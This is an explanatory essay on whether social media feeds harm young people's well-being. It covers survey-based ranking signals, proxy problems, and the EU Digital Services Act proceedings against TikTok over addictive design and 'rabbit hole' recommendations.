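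Other recent studies report similar results. A British government study asked people aged 13 to 17 to accept one of three restrictions for a month: 15 minutes a day on each platform, no use between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., or no social apps at all. 星島日報's *英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善* (2026) reports improvements in well-being, sleep, concentration and family life. Judging how much of this the restrictions caused requires a comparison with similar teenagers who had no restrictions that month. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports benefits for heavy users who already had symptoms such as depression or anxiety. Xiao (2026), in *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms*, describes what appears to be the same research more cautiously, as an association, which might also arise because people use their phones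 less once they start to feel better.

Sceptics answer that the link is weak. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson writes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026) that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for neuroticism, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) uses two large studies to argue that the evidence does not justify the public alarm. The experiments Dolan describes also support the sceptics, at least in doubting that advising young people to cut down will make them feel better.

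Ferguson's argument may understate the harm because it relies on figures adjusted for neuroticism, a tendency to feel worried and low. If social media makes people more neurotic, that adjustment removes part of the harm from the figures. Correlations are unreliable evidence for Haidt's side too. Allcott and colleagues used their own data to estimate the effect without the experiment, by comparing heavy and light users and by following the same people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some showed benefit where the experiment had found harm. A sample of 125,000 reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

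The sceptics make the stronger case that a short break taken alone does not bring large average benefits. But the trials by Allcott and colleagues and those Dolan describes involved adults, and social media can seriously harm a few people even if the average effect is small. If teenagers are in the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, trials in which individuals quit alone will also understate how much teenagers would gain if their whole class quit. A trial that randomly assigned entire schools could measure that gain.

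### Teaching a model to predict survey answers

Platforms also survey their own users, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how. The paper draws on public and leaked documents and on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and an institute. Much of what the participants reported is private, so outsiders can check only part of it.

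Companies survey users about single posts and about the whole service. YouTube has asked viewers what they thought of a video, and Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time. Each user answers very few of these questions, so engineers train a model on the answers they have, using data about the post, the user and the user's behaviour. The model predicts how everyone else would have answered, and the ranking formula includes this prediction with its own weight.

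YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have described such models publicly, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used surveys of this kind. The surveys have an advantage over likes and "see less" buttons because the company chooses whom to ask at random, whereas most clicks on the buttons come from a small minority of users.

The predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a post with an above-average prediction gets an above-average answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Over billions of rankings, even that small advantage could improve feeds on average, but a prediction is weak evidence of whether a particular post was good for a particular person.

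The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. On five-point scales most people answer 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is such a low standard that it hardly separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube therefore tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. Cunningham and colleagues report that a platform can exploit these effects by searching for an innocuous question whose answers happen to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees say the company chose its "good for the world" question partly because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

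### Quality and retention

Platforms also score the quality of posts without asking the viewer. Some pay people to rate posts, and others train models to recognise clickbait, spam or abuse. Posts that attract people who usually disagree with each other also tend to be of higher quality. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with a politically diverse audience were more respectful and drew less bullying.

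Many workshop participants said that quality often conflicts with engagement, especially on politics and health. This is hard to confirm from the posts people see, because a poor post gets into a feed only if it is very engaging. Quality and engagement would therefore seem opposed in feeds even if they were unrelated among all posts. The participants still thought the conflict was real and large. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

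Over longer periods the conflict may disappear:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms from some users' ranking | After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active than other users |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen |

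Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would have led Facebook to drop its quality terms and YouTube to keep its tabloid videos. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, although other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for such an association.

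Effects on well-being are much harder to find. Changes to ranking usually shift well-being, polarisation and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Published accounts of Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula did not establish whether it made anyone happier, but a leaked document cited by Cunningham and colleagues describes a relevant survey. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had spent six months without the recent changes, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 SD. In a similar comparison that year, the formula raised the number of very satisfied users by 0.5%, so the people who told Facebook that their feeds had become worse may have been reacting to something else.

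Narrower goals are easier to reach. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative comparison with other people by 2% but did not change general well-being. According to another internal document, only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to change the setting themselves, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Controls that few people use can still improve the feeds of people who never use them. Facebook trained a model on the rare occasions when users dismissed a post. Adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral posts by 8–10%.

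### When a predicted answer becomes a proxy

Survey answers reflect what people value better than clicks do, but a feed that maximises predicted answers is still optimising a proxy. Suppose a feed contains equal numbers of motivational speeches and baking videos. The model predicts average ratings of 4.5 for the speeches and 4.2 for the baking, but viewers actually give the speeches 4.0 and the baking 4.2. If the company ranks by predicted rating and speeches fill the feed, the average predicted rating rises from 4.35 to 4.5, while the average real rating falls from 4.1 to 4.0. Errors like this are likely, because several platforms found that the same model worked better for some kinds of content than others. Creators could make the problem worse by learning which kinds of video the model overrates.

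The company could catch this error by continuing to survey a random sample of viewers and comparing their answers with the predictions. But viewers' actual answers can also improve without their lives getting better. Maya already gives her late-night videos 4 out of 5, and a feed that raised this to 5 might make her lose more sleep. To detect this, the company would have to keep some measures out of the ranking. It could train the model on "worth your time" and judge the results by asking people how many hours they would have chosen to spend, or how well they sleep. Once engineers used those answers for ranking, or to choose between versions of the feed, they would need new measures.

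Companies already keep long-term control groups, withholding new features from some users for six to twelve months and comparing them with everyone else. If they asked both groups about sleep, symptoms and regret, they could detect harm that builds up too slowly to appear in a two-week test. They should also look at small groups of users separately, as YouTube did when it designed a change for the 5% of viewers who saw the most unhealthy content. Like other live tests, these comparisons don't measure the effects of changing everyone's feed at once.

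All these checks fail if the company chooses the questions and publishes only the answers it likes. A panel recruited and surveyed by outsiders avoids this because the company cannot reword the questions or train on the answers. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has run surveys of this kind and confirmed many of Meta's internal findings on users' negative experiences. A panel alone cannot show what caused a change in its members' well-being. To find the cause, the company would have to randomly assign some members to a different ranking and let the outsiders collect the answers.

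## What regulators find when they inspect a platform

A company that surveys its own users can choose the questions and withhold the answers. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) limits that freedom for very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users there). Each must assess the harm its service may cause, take measures against it, pay for an independent audit and open some of its data to researchers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them. It designated TikTok as a very large platform on 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

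### Who sees what

Article 34 of the DSA requires large platforms to assess their systemic risks every year. *Just One More Video…* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by three legal scholars, explains that a company must look for actual or foreseeable harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being, among other things, and consider how the design of its recommender contributes. Showing that harm is foreseeable takes less evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, so a company can't wait for an experiment to show that its ranking makes people unhappy before it assesses that risk.

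Article 35 then requires measures against those risks that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Three further articles let other people check the company's work or avoid its ranking:

| Step | Who acts | What they can see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The company | All its own data | The report, minus confidential passages |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | The company | Its own test results | A description of the measures |
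| Audit (Article 37) | An auditor the company hires | Internal data, premises and staff | The audit report, minus confidential passages |
| Feed without profiling (Article 38) | The user | Only the resulting feed | A setting in the app |
| Data access (Article 40) | Researchers | Public data, or internal data that a regulator has approved | Whatever the researchers publish |

The Commission sees more than anyone else outside the companies because it receives the full reports and can demand internal documents or order a company to explain its algorithms. National regulators sit on the European Board for Digital Services, which publishes a yearly overview of recurring risks, most recently the *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first overview, researchers urge the Board to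 examine the companies' assessments critically and to use analyses by academics and civil society.

Article 38 gives users the most direct remedy. It requires every very large platform to offer a version of its feed without profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. On TikTok, that version shows videos that are popular locally or worldwide, so the time a user spends on sad videos cannot affect what it shows. But it helps only people who find the setting and want to use it, and optional settings can go largely unused. Very few Instagram users changed the one that hides like counts.

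### The proceedings against TikTok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in 2024. It has since issued several sets of preliminary findings, which resemble charges more than verdicts. TikTok can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply. The Commission may then rule that TikTok has broken the law, accept binding promises to change, or drop the case.

| Subject | Preliminary findings | Position in November 2026 |
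|---|---|---|
| Advertising records | May 2025 | Closed in December 2025 with binding commitments |
| Researchers' access to data | October 2025 | Open |
| Addictive design | February 2026 | Open |
| Minors' accounts | July 2026 | Open |
| Rabbit holes | November 2026 | Open |

In a round-up published on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described the rabbit-hole finding as preliminary.

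The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. It accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought that users could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily and that parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

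Internal documents from American lawsuits support the criticism of the screen-time tools. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared these documents with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok published in Europe. They found that often fewer than 2% of minors used the companies' main safety tools, and that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. TikTok's leaders initially required that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%. For users who averaged two hours a day, that would be a reduction of at most six minutes.

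The 5% limit resembles Mark Zuckerberg's condition that fixes to Facebook's feed must not reduce engagement too much. In both cases, managers limited how well a remedy could work before they knew how much it would help. Much of the material comes from plaintiffs' filings and expert reports, so the record is selective. It still shows that TikTok could measure the effects of its tools, although its European risk reports do not include those effects.

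The July findings have less to do with ranking and concern who can see minors' videos on TikTok. Minors can make their accounts public, and the For You feed can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks TikTok to show minors' videos by default only to users the minor has accepted, and to stop recommending them in the For You feed. TikTok replied that its teen accounts already have more than 50 privacy and safety features (Tar, *TikTok faces EU preliminary findings over minors' account settings*, 2026).

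### What investigators tested in November

According to the European Commission's preliminary findings in November (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*), the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

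*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes the investigation from that briefing. Officials obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One such video may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable user.

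They also tested the ways in which a run of similar videos is supposed to end:

- **Dispersion.** TikTok's software for varying the feed was ineffective, in their judgement.
- **Refreshing the feed.** This helped only briefly.
- **Pressing "not interested".** This stopped working after a while.

The last result differs from what Liu and colleagues found on YouTube, where persistent use of the same button removed most of a topic from the homepage. The platforms may work differently, or a button may clear a topic for the length of an audit and then lose its effect as the user keeps watching.

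One official said that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Test accounts can show whether a safeguard interrupts a run of similar videos without interpreting any parameters. Opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to judging a feed's output than to explaining it. An engineer repairing the feed would still need to know why the dispersion software failed.

Outsiders cannot yet check the results because officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. The secrecy is sensible, but it leaves the public with a summary of unpublished tests and a company's denial. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Tech Policy Press (*The EU Wants to Label Addictive Design a Systemic Risk*). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok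 to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and says it gives users direct control over what they see. The Commission could publish enough of its data to settle whether "not interested" keeps working, and still not reveal how its test accounts avoid detection.

The evidence for harm is also weaker than the evidence for repetition. Recordings of a feed can show that it repeats a theme, and Amnesty International had already found this kind of repetition using test accounts. The claim that repetition worsens anxiety or eating disorders depends on expert opinion and other research. None of the feed experiments described earlier randomly assigned teenagers to feeds with and without runs of sad videos. The DSA doesn't require such an experiment, so a decision against TikTok could be legally sound even if the size of the effect remains unknown.

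### The changes the Commission wants

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. It also wants controls that are easier to find and regular tests of the recommender (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*). In the two-selves model, these changes would give the reflective self more influence.

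The change could help someone who watches sad videos on impulse and would rather see something else, but it would do less for a teenager with an eating disorder who asks for weight-loss videos. Most people rarely use feedback controls, so TikTok would have to ask users directly or predict their answers, and a predicted answer is another proxy. This makes the demand for regular testing valuable, as long as the tests examine what users see and how they feel as well as what they say they prefer.

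If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, does not publish its revenue, but Tech Policy Press cites a report that it hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion. Ströbele Romero notes that actual fines have been far lower. Officials told her that TikTok had cooperated and they wanted to fix the problem rather than impose a penalty.

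In the advertising case, for example, TikTok settled by agreeing to publish advertisements as they appear in users' feeds and to update its records faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Anyone can check whether an advertisement is in a public archive, but checking a promise to reduce harmful repetition would require a definition of repetition, a way to measure it and someone outside the company to do the measuring.

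### A safety rating based on the wrong count

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm well-being even when each video is within its rules. A measure that only checks individual videos against those rules could therefore miss the harm. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025) points out that TikTok had made a similar admission in its 2024 report. The company therefore foresaw the problem, and the dispute is about how well it assessed the risk and what it did in response.

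*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) traces TikTok's reasoning in the report. TikTok places Concentrated Content in a category called "Online Engagement Risks" and rates the whole category's severity as Medium-High and its probability as Likely, which gives a risk of Medium-High before any safeguards. TikTok lowers the rating to Medium after accounting for its safeguards.

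TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, which is meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when repeated. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so these removals are not evidence that it works.

A hypothetical teenager's feed of 100 videos illustrates the difference:

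| | No safeguards | Removal only | Removal and working dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos that break the rules | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Permitted videos about sadness | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Other videos | 58 | 60 | 90 |
| Success rate measured by removals | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The removal score is perfect in both of the last two columns, although one feed contains four times as many sad videos as the other. TikTok could remove every forbidden video without reducing the rabbit-hole effect. Removals are a proxy for safety, just as watch time is a proxy for satisfaction, and the company has both numbers readily available.

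The combined rating also covers extended use, comparison with other people and dangerous challenges. If TikTok made challenges much safer and changed nothing else, the overall risk could fall even though the risk from repetition stayed the same. Isola also found little information on how often TikTok recommends similar videos after a first viewing or whether they become more extreme. TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

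TikTok attributes risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which shifts attention from the feed to its users. Users do influence their recommendations, but under Article 34, companies must assess how the recommender's design contributes to those risks. An EU official told journalists that investigators had found "really serious shortcomings" in several of TikTok's risk reports, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

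TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin recounts the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom the company had withheld changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This does not show that the changes would have protected him, but TikTok could have compared the group with other users to measure how much the changes reduced repetition, and included the result in a risk report.

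The case also shows a limit to the use of long-term control groups, which are the best way to detect slow harm from a new feature. A company that already expects a safeguard to protect vulnerable children is much less justified in withholding it from a control group of them. It could instead give the safeguard to all minors at once and compare weaker and stronger versions among consenting adults.

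### What auditors and researchers can check

An independent auditor should notice when a company's evidence doesn't match its claim. Under Article 37, the company chooses and pays the auditor, whose opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Companies published their first audits alongside their first risk assessments in late 2024, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025).

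An auditor can easily confirm that a feed without profiling exists or that a company wrote its risk report on time. Judging whether a safeguard works is harder. The DSA sets no figure for acceptable repetition, so the auditor has to choose one or accept the company's. For example, an auditor could verify that TikTok's dispersion software is running on every server without learning whether users see fewer sad videos.

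Outsiders who rely on published documents can assess less than the auditors can. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed how the companies' second round of risk reports dealt with elections and public debate. They found no substantive progress since the first round, and recommender systems were still the part that readers could assess least. Chapman and Steinberg reached a similar conclusion about the protection of minors. The reports list safeguards but give no figures for how much each one reduces a risk.

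Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get the missing figures. The older one covers public data, such as posts and their view counts. TikTok lets approved researchers in the EU collect this data through a special interface, but NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian research group, found no equivalent for Brazil. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that data access for researchers was not working properly at TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

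On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Unlike the findings against TikTok, this is a formal decision, which X can challenge in court. It covers the checkmark, X's advertising records and researchers' access to data. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

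Researchers could not tell from public data whether dispersion works, because view counts don't show which videos one person saw in a row. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator (Ireland's, for TikTok). They must show that their project concerns a systemic risk and that they can protect the data. The company can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

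Under the new rules, researchers may request data such as viewing histories, data used for personalisation and the results of live tests. A team could therefore ask TikTok to compare users with stronger and weaker dispersion, which would provide the evidence that its risk report lacks. The results would still depend on what TikTok had chosen to record. If it had never asked users about their mood, for example, it would have no such responses to share.

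### Other legal approaches

Since March 2022, China has required services that can sway public opinion to register their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, state each algorithm's type and purpose, and submit a report on its safety. They must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and they may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Officials can use the registry to see which systems exist and whom to question, but a description of an algorithm's purpose is not evidence of its effects. The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values", so the state also uses its oversight to influence which views people see.

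A 2024 California law prohibits platforms from giving minors a feed ranked on information about them unless a parent consents. It exempts posts and authors the user has expressly requested, so, like the European Commission, it distinguishes between what people ask for and what a system infers. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of the law before trial. This approach needs no yearly report or theory of which videos are harmful. But it also removes personalisation that may be good for some teenagers, and a feed of generally popular videos could be worse for them.

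Singapore's regulator gives companies a template for their yearly safety reports, and TikTok followed it in its 100-page report for 2025. The DSA lets each company choose how to structure its reports. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta divides its risks into 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams, while TikTok uses four broad categories. A common template would make companies easier to compare, but it would improve the evidence only if companies had to report outcomes, such as how many similar videos the most exposed 1% of teenagers see in a session.

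### Vague duties and slow cases

Slaughter and May (2026), a British law firm, points out that the DSA neither prohibits nor defines "addictive design". TikTok has to infer from general duties that infinite scroll may be illegal. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are more specific about minors, with recommendations such as switching off autoplay by default, but they do not specify how many similar videos are too many.

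Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International also wants clearer standards, though for the opposite reason. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that regulators have to prove each failure against standards nobody set out in advance. Dittmer wants binding design rules and a requirement that companies prove with specific evidence that they comply.

Precise rules are also proxies, so a platform can satisfy them without achieving their purpose. If the law allowed no more than three sad videos in a row, a feed could insert a cooking clip after every three, and three-quarters of the videos would still be sad. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, has a similar loophole. According to Martin, it would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending videos to children. A company could comply by giving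 a survey prediction a tiny weight in its formula. A general duty to be effective covers such tricks, so there is a case for keeping it alongside any precise limits.

Slaughter and May also liken the procedure to self-incrimination, because companies must describe risks that the Commission can later accuse them of neglecting. This could discourage candour. Chapman and Steinberg found detailed data on compulsive use in the American court documents but little in the European reports. Legal caution could explain the difference, though the comparison doesn't prove that it was the motive. If every platform had to report the same figures, honest disclosure would put a company at less of a disadvantage to its competitors.

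The delay is harder to defend. The Commission spent two and a half years investigating before it issued the rabbit-hole findings, and Ströbele Romero notes that the proceedings have no fixed deadlines. A teenager who was 14 when the case opened is now nearly an adult. A model that retrained every hour, as those on Instagram's Explore page can, would change about 22,000 times in that period. The findings may still hold, since they concern a pattern that may survive each retraining, but regulators would have to repeat the tests to know.

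### Ranking rules and free speech

Officials stressed that the rabbit-hole case was not about removing content, but it does concern lawful videos, which fewer people will see if the feed recommends them less. Many of the videos that worried Amnesty's reviewers showed people describing their own struggles. Some of those people may be helping viewers, and software that limits "sad" videos could reduce their audience too.

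Dispersion, TikTok's existing safeguard, requires someone to decide which themes are dangerous when shown too often, and a government could press a platform to add political protest to the list. The Commission's proposal to base recommendations on explicit requests instead of viewing time requires no such decision, because the same rule applies to a video about depression and one about football. This makes the proposal easier to defend on free-speech grounds, though it may protect people less when they ask for content that harms them.

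American courts have been wary of laws that make platforms explain how they treat particular kinds of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment because they required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. TikTok still published a report under that law for the second half of 2025. The New Mexico judge also cited the First Amendment as one reason for not interfering with Meta's algorithms.

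FEE, an American free-market group, objects more broadly that a state exceeds its role when it penalises the design that made an app successful. It argues that parents and users should manage their own habits, and warns that companies tend to apply European rules worldwide to avoid fines. The argument about responsibility is strongest for adults who can see what a feed is doing and change it. It is much weaker if the Commission is right that "not interested" stops working, because people cannot manage their habits with a control that does not respond.
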